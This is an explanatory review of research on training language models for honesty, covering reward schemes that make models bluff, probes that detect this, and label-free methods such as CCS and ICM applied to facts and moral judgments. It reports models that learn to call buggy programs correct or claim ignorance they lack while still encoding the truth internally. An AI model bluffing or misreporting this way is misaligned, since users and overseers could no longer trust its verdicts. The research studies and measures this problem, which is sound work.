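Bottman and Oblomkov tested the rule on code, logic puzzles and grade-school mathematics. In the logic puzzles, the model had to decide whether a goal followed from given facts and rules. Either verdict could be proved, but they chose to reward "derivable" without a proof so that it would have the same role as "correct" in the code task. They measured honesty as the share of buggy programs that a model called buggy, or the share of underivable goals that it called underivable. They counted a run as collapsed if this share ended at 20% or less, and as surviving if it ended at 60% or more.

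No run with a ratio above 1 collapsed. The most convincing comparison kept the rewards fixed and changed the model's skill. A logic model with a success rate of 0.66 had a ratio of 0.92, and all three of its runs collapsed. Earlier training raised the success rate to 0.77 and the ratio to 1.07, and none of the three runs from that model collapsed.

In the mathematics task, "I don't know" earned a guaranteed reward, so collapse meant that the model claimed ignorance of things it knew. The model was right about 70% of the time, so the break-even penalty for errors was 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. It declined 1% to 3% of the problems when the penalty was a quarter of the break-even level and at least 99% when it was four times that level, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training. Under Kalai and colleagues' rule, a model decides whether to answer question by question,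 but in this experiment, as with Granite, a strong incentive to decline led the model to decline nearly all questions.

### Why improvement can rescue honesty

The success rate changes during training. Since the checker rewards only counterexamples that work, the model gets better at finding them. If $p = 0.7$, $b = 0.5$ and $r = 0.68$, the ratio starts at 0.95, and bluffing is rewarded slightly more than honesty. If $p$ then rises to 0.75, the ratio passes 1 and honesty is rewarded more. But the model improves only while it still makes attempts, and bluffs are meanwhile replacing them, which is the race in the paper's title.

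To isolate the effect of improvement, Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest verdicts at random. The average reward was the same at the start, but better evidence did not increase it. On the logic puzzles with a ratio of 0.95, honesty fell in all four runs with the checker, to 6% in one of them, and then recovered to between 68% and 85%. The success rate had risen from 0.77 to about 0.87. In all four lottery runs, honesty ended at 1% or less. At a ratio of 0.80, honesty collapsed in the runs with the checker too, so improvement can make up for only a small shortfall.

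One use of this result is to reward checked evidence generously at first and reduce the reward later. On the harder logic puzzles, a model that started with the generous reward stayed at least 67% honest at a reward level where a model without that start fell to between 4% and 15%.

### Why too large a reward backfires

Making $r$ very large failed on code, even though the rule of thumb suggests it could be safe. It failed because the model doesn't learn its verdict on each program separately. When training makes "buggy" more likely for one program, it also makes "buggy" more likely for others, including correct ones. Calling a correct program buggy never earns a reward, since no counterexample can work, but a large enough reward on the buggy programs outweighs this.

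Bottman and Oblomkov trained two code models at several ratios. With a ratio of 2, the models recognized 79% and 78% of the correct programs, about as many as before training. With a ratio of 3, they found more of the bugs, 93% and 87%, but recognized only 45% and 52% of the correct programs and labeled the rest buggy.

When the reward is modest, the same spillover works in the other direction. A model learns to say "correct" about correct programs, and this carries over to buggy ones. At a ratio of 1.25, which is safe by the rule of thumb, the two models' honesty fell to 0% and 7%, then recovered to only 39% and 49% by the end of training. The workable range on code was therefore narrow, around a ratio of 2, although each of these results comes from a single run.

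### What a bluffing model still represents

A model that calls a buggy program correct may be bluffing, or it may have lost the ability to tell buggy programs from correct ones. To find out which, Bottman and Oblomkov used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. They fitted it on a logic model before reinforcement learning, then applied it unchanged to ten collapsed versions of that model. The probe still separated derivable goals from underivable ones, with a discrimination of 0.92 to 0.99. The collapsed models still encoded the distinction but no longer reported it, which fits the usual sense of bluffing.

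However, the probe would need adjustment before it could work as a lie detector. Training had shifted its readings, so with the original cutoff it classified between 55% and 98% of the underivable goals as derivable, much as the models themselves now did. It would need a new cutoff, which would be easiest to find using cases with known answers. Bottman and Oblomkov also tested the probe only on the easier of their two sets of logic puzzles.

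*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found a milder gap of this kind in ten ordinary models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The study measured how strongly each model leaned toward answering rather than declining just before it wrote its first word. This lean differed clearly between answerable and unanswerable questions, with an average discrimination of 0.81, but the models still leaned toward answering on 27% of the unanswerable ones. A small program trained on the internal components behind this decision chose correctly 12.2 percentage points more often than the models did. At least some guessing therefore happens even though the model contains information that should have led it to decline.

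### How partial checking goes wrong

A reward that can check only some answers may look fairly accurate at the start and become much less accurate as training proceeds. Suppose the reward can't test a verdict of "correct" on a program, so it credits every such verdict. Half of 100 programs are buggy, and an untrained model calls 40 of the 50 correct programs correct, along with 15 of the 50 buggy ones. The reward then credits 15 false verdicts. If bluffing gets a higher reward than trying, training moves the model toward calling every program correct, and the reward eventually credits 50 false verdicts, even though the checker hasn't changed.

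The comparison should apply to facts as well, though Bottman and Oblomkov didn't test it on biographies. A scoring system might give 1 point for a claim that a document supports, 0 for one that a document contradicts, and half a point for one that no document mentions. If 40% of a model's checkable claims about obscure botanists hold up, those claims earn an average of 0.4 points each. The model would score higher by filling its biographies with details that no document mentions.

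The exact thresholds may not carry over to other settings. The models had between 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters, training lasted at most 200 steps, and all three tasks were narrow, with a clear set of possible verdicts. Larger models might keep their verdicts on different cases more separate, which would reduce the spillover. But the incentive to bluff comes from the reward scheme, so a larger model would face it too whenever a guaranteed reward exceeded the expected reward for honest attempts.

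Giving no reward for unchecked verdicts works when evidence can support every possible verdict. On the logic puzzles, models rewarded only for valid proofs of either kind stayed between 90% and 99.5% honest. On code, the same policy would mean that only the verdict "buggy" could earn a reward. Bottman and Oblomkov tested a close equivalent by training one model only on buggy programs, and within 30 steps it no longer called any correct program correct. Training on code therefore requires some reward for the verdict "correct", and a developer has to set that reward without a direct test of when the verdict is true. The same difficulty applies to every verdict in ethics.

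## Coherence among answers as a substitute for labels

When no checker can confirm an answer, a method can still compare it with the model's other answers. If a model states that a botanist was born in Linz, and elsewhere that he never left Prague, we can tell without consulting any records that at least one statement is wrong. True statements never contradict each other, so consistency across many answers might substitute for labels. But false statements can also be consistent with each other, and much of the research on this approach concerns whether a method can distinguish a consistent set of truths from other consistent sets of statements.

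### Consistency inside the model

Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) is an early method for finding truth in a model's internal activations instead of its answers. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) turned each yes-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", into two statements, one answered "Yes" and the other "No". Exactly one of the two is true. The model processes both, and a probe converts the activations for each into a number between 0 and 1, which should come to represent the probability that the statement is true. To keep the probe from relying on the last word, the most obvious difference between the statements, the researchers first subtracted the average activation for all "Yes" statements from the activations of each one, and did the same for "No".

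Nobody tells the probe which statements are true. It learns by minimizing

$$\bigl[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\bigr]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2,$$

averaged over all questions, where $p^+$ is its number for the "Yes" statement and $p^-$ its number for the "No" statement. The first term is zero when the two add up to 1. The second prevents the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. If the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No", the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If it gives 0.5 to both, the loss is 0.25, and if it gives 0.9 to both, the loss is 1.45.

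Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly, with a correction for their bias toward particular answers, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on gold labels reached 83.7%. CCS also stayed accurate when the prompt began with wrongly answered questions. These lowered the accuracy of one model's direct answers (UnifiedQA) from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. CCS had apparently found something that the model's answers no longer followed. CCS doesn't determine which end of its scale means "true", so the researchers scored both readings and kept the better one, which is a small use of labels.

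### Other features are consistent too

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that the loss can't single out truth. A probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters. For example, it could give 1 to "Yes" and 0 to "No" for every question with an even number of letters, and the reverse for every other question. Its two numbers would always add up to 1 and the smaller would always be 0, which gives the lowest possible loss. The theorem shows that such a probe exists for every property, but not that training will find it. Which probe training finds depends on which feature is most prominent in the activations.

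Farquhar and colleagues tested this with movie reviews. On unmodified reviews, CCS and two simpler methods separated positive from negative well. When they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, accuracy fell to chance (50%), and many of the CCS probes perfectly separated the "Banana" texts from the "Shed" texts.

A more realistic version added the opinion of a character called Alice, again at random, and the methods predicted her opinion instead of the review's. The researchers point out that the methods may only have detected whether two words in the prompt matched. In another test, Alice gave no opinion on the text in question, but earlier examples showed her misclassifying every text about a company because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave the wrong answer about companies but did well on everything else. The simpler methods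 mostly stayed accurate in this test.

Farquhar and colleagues expect that adding more consistency requirements will not solve the problem. A model that predicts internet text benefits from representing the beliefs of various political groups, cultures and superstitious people, and each set of beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. They present this as a conjecture about future methods, since they tested only methods that existed at the time.

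One attempted repair, *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), sorts the statement pairs into groups with similar activations and normalizes each group separately. In principle, this removes a distracting feature such as "Banana" the same way CCS removes the final "Yes" or "No".

### Labels that predict one another

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) adds a stronger requirement than consistency. Its algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), has a base model label a set of claims as true or false. The labels should not contradict each other, and the model should be able to predict each label from all the others. Wen and colleagues call the second property mutual predictability and offer it as an answer to Farquhar and colleagues' objection.

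To measure it, the algorithm shows the model every claim except one, each with its current label, followed by the remaining claim. It records the probability that the model gives to that claim's current label, then repeats this for every claim and adds up the logarithms:

$$P = \sum_i \log p(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all other labeled claims}),$$

where $x_i$ is a claim and $y_i$ its label. $P$ is close to zero when every label is easy to predict and strongly negative when the labels look arbitrary. The score for the whole set is

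$$U = \alpha P - I,$$

where $I$ counts the contradictions and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. The researchers usually started with $\alpha$ = 50.

Consider four claims:

1. The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon.
2. The Great Wall of China is not visible from the Moon.
3. Einstein failed mathematics at school.
4. Einstein did well in mathematics at school.

Claims 1 and 2 can't both be true, and claims 3 and 4 can't both be true. The table compares four ways to label the four claims, using invented probabilities. For simplicity, every label in a row has the same probability given the other three labels.

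| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Pattern | Probability of each label | P | I | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | The truth | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, false, true, false | Popular belief | 0.80 | −0.89 | 0 | −44.6 |
| True, false, false, true | None | 0.40 | −3.67 | 0 | −183.3 |
| True, true, true, true | Same label throughout | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −14.3 |

The third row contains no contradiction, but it scores worst by far. It labels one myth true and the other false, so three of its labels barely help the model predict the fourth. CCS has no equivalent penalty.

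The last row scores best despite its two contradictions (the formula counts each contradictory pair twice). With $\alpha$ = 50, a contradiction lowers the score only as much as a 4% drop in the probability of one label. Wen and colleagues found that maximizing the score alone left many contradictions, so their algorithm also repairs them directly. Once the algorithm has ruled out the last row, the true labels score best, but only because this imaginary model assigns them higher probabilities than the labels that match popular belief. If the probabilities in the first two rows were swapped, the popular-belief labels would score best.

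### How the search works

Thousands of claims have far too many possible sets of labels to score them all, so ICM builds one set gradually. It starts with about eight claims that have random labels. At each step, it picks a claim, which may already have a label, and gives it the label to which the model assigns a higher probability given the current set. If this contradicts another label, the algorithm tries every consistent combination for the two claims and keeps the one with the highest score.

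The algorithm then compares the new set with the old one. It keeps the change if the score has risen, and if the score has fallen by $d$, it keeps the change with probability $e^{-d/T}$, where $T$ starts at 10 and shrinks during the search. A change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being kept at the first step and about a 2% chance at the thousandth. This technique, simulated annealing, lets the search recover from early mistakes. On TruthfulQA, the benchmark of common misconceptions, starting from eight wrong labels reduced the final accuracy only moderately.

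When the search is over, the researchers train the base model on the labels it produced.

### Results on facts and mathematics

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on claims from TruthfulQA and on solutions to grade-school mathematics problems. In both cases the model judged a given answer, which is a narrower task than producing one. They used 2,560 training claims for each task, with Llama 3.1 70B for TruthfulQA and Llama 3.1 8B for mathematics. The table gives the percentage of new claims that each method judged correctly.

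| Method | TruthfulQA | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, asked directly | about 60 | about 48 |
| CCS | 63.0 | 67.0 |
| Training on labels from GPT-4o | 81.9 | 75.1 |
| Training on labels from ICM | 90.9 | 77.0 |
| Training on gold labels | 92.0 | 78.1 |

ICM came within about one point of gold labels on both tasks. On a third task, deciding which of two blog posts a man had written, it reached 79.7%, against 80.5% for gold labels and an estimated 60% for human judges. That result matters because label-free training would be most useful where people are poor judges. The researchers also ran the algorithm on human preferences and used it in training an assistant. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei applied ICM to moral judgment in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*.

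Wen and colleagues write that they at first thought the results were too good to be true. They reran the experiment from a file without labels, and one of them replicated the findings with different code and a different model. To test whether any labels about as accurate as ICM's would work as well, they added random errors to gold labels until the accuracy matched. Training on these labels gave substantially worse results. ICM's mistakes probably do less harm because they fit the model's existing concept of what the labels mean.

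### The sun-poem test

The same researchers designed a task that ICM could not solve. They imagined someone who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and generated pairs of poems in which exactly one mentioned it. They told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing.

ICM was certain to fail this test, since nothing in the poems or the instructions reveals the preference. The algorithm finds labels that match the model's existing idea of a "better" poem, which usually has little to do with the sun. Wen and colleagues conclude that ICM can only bring out salient concepts, meaning those the model readily picks out when nothing specifies which one is wanted. Correct arithmetic is evidently salient enough. The test can't show what happens when two salient concepts compete.

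### How much the algorithm adds

In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues published *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, a study of which parts of ICM produce its results. They used the same datasets and measured how much of the gap between the base model and gold labels each method closed. If the base model scores 60%, gold labels give 90% and a method reaches 84%, the method has closed 24 of the 30 points, or 80% of the gap.

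Their simplest method put a few claims with random labels into the prompt. This alone closed between 53% and 93% of the gap, depending on the dataset. Random labels contain no information about which claims are true, but the examples show the model the kind of task and the form of answer expected. On mathematics, random labels raised accuracy to only about 61%, while gold labels in the prompt raised it to about 68%.

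A slightly better method, the consistent bootstrap, works in three steps:

- The base model labels a batch of claims without any examples, and a program removes the contradictions. If two solutions to the same problem give different numbers, for example, the program accepts at most the one that the model rates higher.
- Eight of these labeled claims go into a prompt, and the model labels a new batch, which the program corrects in the same way.
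- The new labels serve as examples in a longer prompt, which the model uses to judge the test claims.

This closed 83% to 100% of the gap. Shrivastava and colleagues also trained the model on such labels instead of putting them in a prompt, which closed 91% to 99%. The method never calculates mutual predictability, which Wen and colleagues considered the most important part of ICM, but it may increase mutual predictability indirectly because the model chooses each new label in light of earlier ones. In a discussion of the forum version of *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, a researcher who mentored this follow-up work said they were more skeptical that mutual predictability was essential, and another who was replicating ICM found that consistency mattered much more.

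Some of ICM's apparent gain may also come from a weak starting point. The prompts in its published code ended with a space, and Llama models tend to predict a number instead of a word after a space. Removing the space improved the base model slightly and the random-label method more.

The match with gold labels also depended on the small training sets. The mathematics and preference datasets each have over ten times more labeled examples than Wen and colleagues used. With about 30,000 examples instead of 2,000, training on gold labels improved accuracy by about ten points, while the label-free methods mostly didn't improve and some fell to between 50% and 55%. Shrivastava and colleagues' explanation is that a small training set mainly brings out what the model can already do, while a large one teaches it something new, which a model's own labels can't do. They did not run ICM itself at this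 scale.

### Leaked labels and failed reproductions

Shrivastava and colleagues found a more specific problem with the TruthfulQA result. To detect contradictions, ICM needs information about which answers to a question are compatible, and for TruthfulQA this information came from the gold labels. The model had to give two answers to a question the same label exactly when their gold labels matched.

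One question is about the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host the national government. Its answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg, which all have the same gold label. A model that could identify Rome as a capital but was uncertain about Saint Petersburg would therefore label both correctly. The four answers also contradict each other, so labeling them all true is improbable, which pushes the model further toward the correct label. Removing the labels from the data file wouldn't prevent this if the answers stayed grouped.

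The 90.9% is therefore not a fully label-free result. The leak probably doesn't account for most of that accuracy, since Wen and colleagues found that accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately when they removed the consistency rule. The mathematics result doesn't have this flaw, because a program can check whether two solutions give the same number without access to the correct answer.

Shrivastava and colleagues also tried to reproduce ICM from its published code, using settings that the original researchers confirmed. On the preference data, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the algorithm had labeled all 256 examples. On the blog posts, it rose to about 65%, then fell to about 60%. Other researchers told them of similar problems. Shrivastava's team did not report trying TruthfulQA or mathematics, so these failures mainly show that the search is unstable.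 Stopping at the peak would require labels to locate it, as with majority voting.

Computing time is another obstacle. Each step of ICM runs the model once for every claim already labeled, so doubling the number of claims roughly quadruples the computation. Labeling 256 examples with the 70-billion-parameter model took hours on four high-end chips, while the bootstrap labeled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

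### When something is more salient than truth

In all these datasets, truth (or whatever the gold labels recorded) may have been the most salient feature. For *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets with other salient features. They tested CCS, bootstrapped prompting and several other methods on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They used bootstrapped prompting instead of ICM because it produces similarly accurate labels with much less compute.

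The first dataset paired a right and a wrong solution to each grade-school mathematics problem. Canavan and colleagues added a feature to one of the two solutions, chosen at random so that the feature was unrelated to correctness. When the prompt indicated that a character agreed with the chosen solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. When the chosen solution had extra punctuation, most methods stayed within five points of their original accuracy, and when it was in a different tense, most stayed within two. The researchers infer that agreement with a character is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense, but this is an interpretation of the results, since they didn't measure salience separately.

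The second dataset, LIAR, consists of public statements that the fact-checking site PolitiFact rated. Each statement has one label for accuracy and another for political leaning, and the two are uncorrelated. Every method sorted the statements mainly by leaning when prompted about leaning, and almost every method still did so when prompted about truth. The one exception, which combined many probes into a single vote, had the same problem on a dataset of online comments. On that dataset, most methods prompted to find sexually explicit comments were at least as good at finding toxic ones.

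These results are more worrying than those with "Banana" and "Shed", because nobody had to plant the distracting feature. Much ordinary text about public affairs has a political leaning. The researchers also stated clearly in the prompts which feature they wanted, so careful wording is not enough to prevent the mistake. However, the experiments left out methods that train the whole model, and truth might be more salient in a larger model than in one with 8 billion parameters.

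Canavan and colleagues could see the failure only because they had both sets of labels. A developer without labels would get confident, mutually consistent verdicts about public statements, with no sign that the verdicts tracked the speaker's party. The researchers call this a silent failure and warn that good scores on standard benchmarks could hide it.

### A theory of why coherence works

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theoretical defense. They define the coherence of a complete set of answers $a_1, a_2, \ldots$ as

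$$\chi = \sum_n \log_2 p(a_n \mid a_1, \ldots, a_{n-1}),$$

which is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole set together. In their example, someone names a sauce for burgers and a sauce for fries. The model gives a 30% chance to mayonnaise on both. The remaining 70% is split equally among four other combinations, two with mustard on the burger and two with some other sauce. Considered alone, mustard is a likelier burger sauce than mayonnaise, at 35% to 30%. But the most coherent pair of answers is mayonnaise on both, at 30% against 17.5% for any other pair. Taking the answers together can therefore overturn the favorite answer to a single question.

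Coherence has a second meaning, which the theory relies on. With a suitable code based on the model's probabilities, −χ is roughly the number of bits needed to write the answers down. A coherent set of answers is therefore one with a short description. Statisticians have long preferred hypotheses with short descriptions, because there are few of them, and one that fits the known cases is unlikely to do so by luck. Qiu and colleagues prove a version of this for coherence. With probability $1-\delta$, the accuracy of a set of answers on all questions differs from its accuracy on $N$ labeled ones by at most

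$$\sqrt{\frac{-2\chi + \log_2 e + \log_2(1/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

With 1,000 labeled questions and $\delta$ = 0.05, a set of answers that takes 50 bits to describe has an overall accuracy within 23 percentage points of its accuracy on the labeled ones. For a set that takes 10 bits, the margin is 11 points.

Qiu and colleagues' main theorem is that the guaranteed accuracy is highest when the model supplying the probabilities is as close as possible to the process that generates the correct answers. They argue that a pretrained model is the best available choice because it has learned from the largest sample of text.

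The theory supports only limited conclusions about ICM. It assumes that the order of examples makes no difference to a model, which is only approximately true of language models. Its main theorem covers only very unlucky outcomes and is about maximizing a guaranteed minimum, so it doesn't show that coherence beats other methods in ordinary cases. ICM is also similar but not identical to the method in the theory, because it predicts each label from all the others instead of only the earlier ones.

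The largest gap is that the formula guarantees nothing when $N$, the number of labeled questions, is zero. Qiu and colleagues reply that the pretrained model has in effect already absorbed labeled examples from its training text. They conjecture that maximizing coherence alone is equivalent to using labels explicitly, but their argument for this is informal.

Their experiments give the theory some support. In one, a very small model had to distinguish GPT-5's honest solutions to hard mathematics problems from deliberately deceptive ones. The model rated the deceptive solutions as more probable when it judged them one at a time, but groups of related honest solutions gained more probability from being read together than deceptive groups did. In another experiment, the researchers repeatedly resampled a one-billion-parameter model's answers to 100 grade-school problems, each time in light of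 its other answers. Accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% after 40 rounds. Accuracy in the best round of each run averaged 45.9%, so later rounds lost part of the gain.

In a third experiment, coherence rose without any connection to accuracy. Qiu and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku repeatedly answer twelve scientific and four emotional questions, each time in light of its other answers. The scientific answers gradually took on the style of the emotional ones, until the model described photosynthesis as "A sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". They chose this case because the effect was especially clear, and two other set-ups gave less consistent results.

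### Whether the theory answers the salience objection

Qiu and colleagues consider whether their method might settle on something coherent but false, such as a conspiracy theory. They answer that a pretrained model has been trained on so much factual text that most such falsehoods would score badly. They add that this requires the true answers to be more coherent, by the model's own probabilities, than an average set of answers drawn from it. Otherwise, the guarantee is empty and the method may converge on a falsehood.

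This answer is reasonable for an isolated conspiracy theory but weaker for the rivals that Farquhar and colleagues had in mind. A pretrained model was also trained on a lot of text by people who share a myth or a political outlook, and the process that generated this text differs from the process that generates correct answers. Llama's training text did not prevent most methods from sorting the LIAR statements by political leaning.

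The condition also seems too weak for training without labels. A search for the most coherent set of answers will choose the truth only if it is more coherent than every alternative, not just the average one. In the table of four claims, raising the probability of each "popular belief" label from 0.80 to 0.95 would give the myths the highest score, although the truth would still score far better than the labels with no pattern. The theory therefore explains when coherence should fail, but doesn't guarantee that the truth will be most coherent in a particular case. To find out, a developer would have to compare the true answers with the alternatives, which requires gold labels for at least a sample of the questions.

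## Label-free methods applied to moral judgment

ICM, an algorithm that labels claims by their coherence, can label a moral claim such as "It was wrong of Ana to break her promise" as easily as a factual claim about the Great Wall of China. In January 2026, Alizadeh and colleagues used it to label everyday moral claims, and most of the labels agreed with human verdicts.

### Moral labels from base models

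The researchers tested four open base models: Llama-3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, Mistral-7B and OLMo2-13B. The claims came from two collections. One is the Commonsense Norm Bank, which holds about 1.7 million judgments by crowd workers. The researchers sampled 2,024 of these. One item is the claim that it is polite to quit a job with no notice, which the model has to label true or false.

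The other collection, ETHICS, has more than 130,000 short scenarios in five parts, of which they used four. The commonsense part asks, for example, whether it was clearly wrong to feed a neighbor's dog expired meat. The deontology part asks whether an excuse is reasonable, the justice part whether someone's reason for deserving something holds up, and the utilitarian part which of two experiences is more pleasant. (The researchers' table lists 1,024 items from each part, but their text gives 2,024 in total.)

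On Norm Bank, ICM's labels matched the gold labels at least 81% of the time for every model. When asked directly, the smaller Llama did barely better than chance and the larger one reached about 75%. The assistant versions of the models did better than the base models but worse than ICM. The results on ETHICS varied more:

| Part of ETHICS | Model | Base model, asked directly (%) | ICM labels (%) |
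|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | Llama-3.1-8B | 65 | 86 |
| Commonsense | Mistral-7B | 67 | 96 |
| Deontology and justice | Llama-3.1-8B | about 58 | 80 |
| Deontology and justice | Llama-3.1-70B | below 80 | 94 |
| Utilitarian | Llama-3.1-8B | 52 | 60 |
| Utilitarian | Mistral-7B | 49 | 60 |
| Utilitarian | Llama-3.1-70B | 76 | 82 |

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the small utilitarian gains to the difficulty of weighing consequences for several people. Their sample item suggests a simpler explanation. It describes two afternoons of hide-and-seek with a younger brother, who giggles in one version and gets tired enough to nap without whining in the other. Deciding which was more pleasant takes little moral theory, but the difference is subtle, and the smaller models may not recognize it readily enough for ICM to elicit the right judgment. The largest model got 76% of these items right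 without help.

The researchers also trained models on ICM's labels. On Norm Bank, three of the four did slightly better than models trained on human labels, and on most parts of ETHICS the two groups did about equally well. The groups aren't fully comparable because, by the researchers' description, the models trained on human labels started as assistants and the others as base models.

More importantly, they did not try prompts with random labels. Such prompts closed more than half of the gap to gold labels in experiments by Shrivastava and colleagues, so it is unclear how much of the 21-point gain on commonsense morality comes from coherence.

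### What the gold labels record

The gold labels in both collections are the verdicts of ordinary people. Norm Bank was released as a description of what participants thought, not as a moral standard. For ETHICS, English-speaking crowd workers in the United States, Canada and Britain wrote and labeled short scenarios. ETHICS includes a scenario only if enough labelers agreed, for example four out of five. Its longer cases come from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and again it includes only those with lopsided votes.

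Suppose 70% of people would excuse Ana in the promise case, and five randomly chosen people judge it. There is a 53% chance that at least four excuse her and a 3% chance that at least four condemn her. The remaining 44% of the time, the filter drops the item from the benchmark. If 95% of people would excuse her, the filter would keep the item 98% of the time. The filter therefore keeps easy cases more often than disputed ones, but it still keeps some disputed cases and gives them a label that makes them look settled.

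A score of 86% on commonsense morality thus means that the model usually predicts the majority verdict of a particular group of people, on cases where that group mostly agrees. This is a real ability and is useful for an assistant that has to avoid offending people, but the model could score just as well if the majority were wrong. ETHICS and Norm Bank also aren't independent evidence of this ability, since Norm Bank includes the commonsense part of ETHICS.

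Others have raised similar objections to *Delphi*, an earlier model trained on Norm Bank. Many people found its moral verdicts intuitive. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), critics objected to the narrow range of people behind the data, and to presenting the model as a future source of moral judgment when it reproduced what those people had said.

Results on unfiltered dilemmas suggest that the filter matters. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared the share of people who judged an action acceptable with the share of model answers that called it acceptable. The shares were close when nearly everyone agreed. On the dilemmas that divided people most, the shares differed by about 34 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT models, which often settled on a single verdict, usually "acceptable".

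Agreement on verdicts can also hide disagreement about reasons. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority verdict of human annotators 88% to 89% of the time, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other. But the annotators and models also recorded the moral grounds for their verdicts, and the models relied on different grounds from the annotators. If one judge excuses Ana because she helped a sick colleague and another excuses her because her brother could take a taxi, they will disagree about the same case without taxis.

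### Whether the models had seen the answers

ETHICS and Norm Bank had been public for several years when Meta released Llama-3.1 in 2024, so their labels may have been in its training text. Alizadeh and colleagues report no check for this. For the cases drawn from Reddit, the training text could also have included the original discussions and their verdicts, even if it did not include the benchmark.

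Wen and colleagues also had to consider whether Llama had memorized the answers to their factual and mathematical tests. They could not search its training text, but argued that a model that had memorized the answers would not have done so badly when asked directly. That argument is somewhat reassuring for the smaller Llama on Norm Bank, which began near chance, but weaker for the larger one, which began at 75%. It is not conclusive in either case, because a badly worded prompt can keep a model from using what it has learned.

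Prior exposure to the data is less of a concern here than in mathematics, where a model that has memorized a solution has not shown that it can solve the problem. A model can learn people's moral views only from what people have written, so reading thousands of Reddit verdicts is a legitimate way to become good at predicting the next one. Memorizing the exact test items would still inflate the score, so a fairer test would use new scenarios written and judged after the models' training ended.

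### Bias, rights and factual honesty

Alizadeh and colleagues also tested for social bias. They combined 38 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people to make 8,094 statements such as "women have the right to equal pay". The base models failed to affirm a group's rights in 12.0% of cases, the assistants in 9.9% and ICM in 4.1%. The improvement was largest for categories such as appearance, race and socioeconomic status, and smallest for religion, sexual orientation and gender identity.

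Part of this improvement may come from ICM's score, which favors uniform labels. The correct label for most of the statements is "true", and statements about different groups and rights rarely contradict each other, so the score favors labeling nearly everything true. A few statements are reversed, for example by claiming that a group is "arbitrarily arrested, detained, or exiled". Separate results for these would help show whether ICM had reduced bias or had mostly learned to label statements true.

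The test can also penalize factual honesty. One of its statements is that people from North Korea are entitled to a fair and public hearing. A model that labels this false might be expressing prejudice, or it might be describing North Korean courts. In a second version of the test, the statements were about what rights people should have, and every model made fewer errors. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that the models have learned people's aspirations, but errors could also have fallen because some of the original ones were accurate descriptions of the world.

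### Rewarding answers with learned preferences

Labeling claims is a narrow task, so both research groups also used ICM to train assistants, through a reward model that scores answers during reinforcement learning. Alizadeh and colleagues used ICM to label 4,000 Norm Bank items and trained a first Mistral-based reward model on those labels. They used that model to label the rest of the roughly 199,000 items, then trained the final reward model on the whole set. Its verdicts matched held-out human verdicts 71.3% to 75.4% of the time, which they describe as close to the rate for a reward model trained on human labels.

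They then trained one assistant with each reward model for 10,000 episodes and compared the answers. The assistant trained without human labels won 71.7% of the comparisons, but the researchers don't name the judge. If the judge was the reward model used to train the winner, the win would mean little, because that assistant was trained to score well with that model. Alizadeh and colleagues left the experiment out of the version they presented at a conference, and the result is weak evidence until someone repeats it with an independent judge.

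Wen and colleagues' experiments are better documented. The researchers first applied ICM to Alpaca, a set of user requests with two answers each, where the task is to choose the more helpful and harmless one. A model trained on ICM's labels chose correctly 68.0% of the time, compared with 65.5% for one trained on human labels and 65.2% for one trained on GPT-4o's labels.

Here "correctly" means in agreement with the majority of four people, whereas each human label used for training came from one person. Individual labels reflect a lot of personal taste and carelessness. ICM probably did better because a base model can predict fairly well what most people prefer, and one person's choices are only a rough measure of that. The advantage was small, and Shrivastava and colleagues later had trouble reproducing ICM's labels on preference data.

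To train an assistant, Wen and colleagues used a version of ICM that can handle longer texts. It splits the data into parts, trains a copy of the model on the labels of all the parts except one, and uses that copy to relabel the remaining part. They used this method to label which answer was more helpful, harmless and honest in each of 5,000 pairs, and trained a reward model based on Claude 4 Sonnet on those labels. They trained a second reward model on the human labels that Anthropic uses for its products. They then used each reward model to train an assistant for 250,000 episodes.

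Anthropic's reward model for Claude 4 Opus judged the two assistants equally good on average. The one trained without human labels did better on conversation and safety but worse on mathematics and code. Wen and colleagues suspect that the human labels were especially good in those last two areas, where careful people can establish which answer is right.

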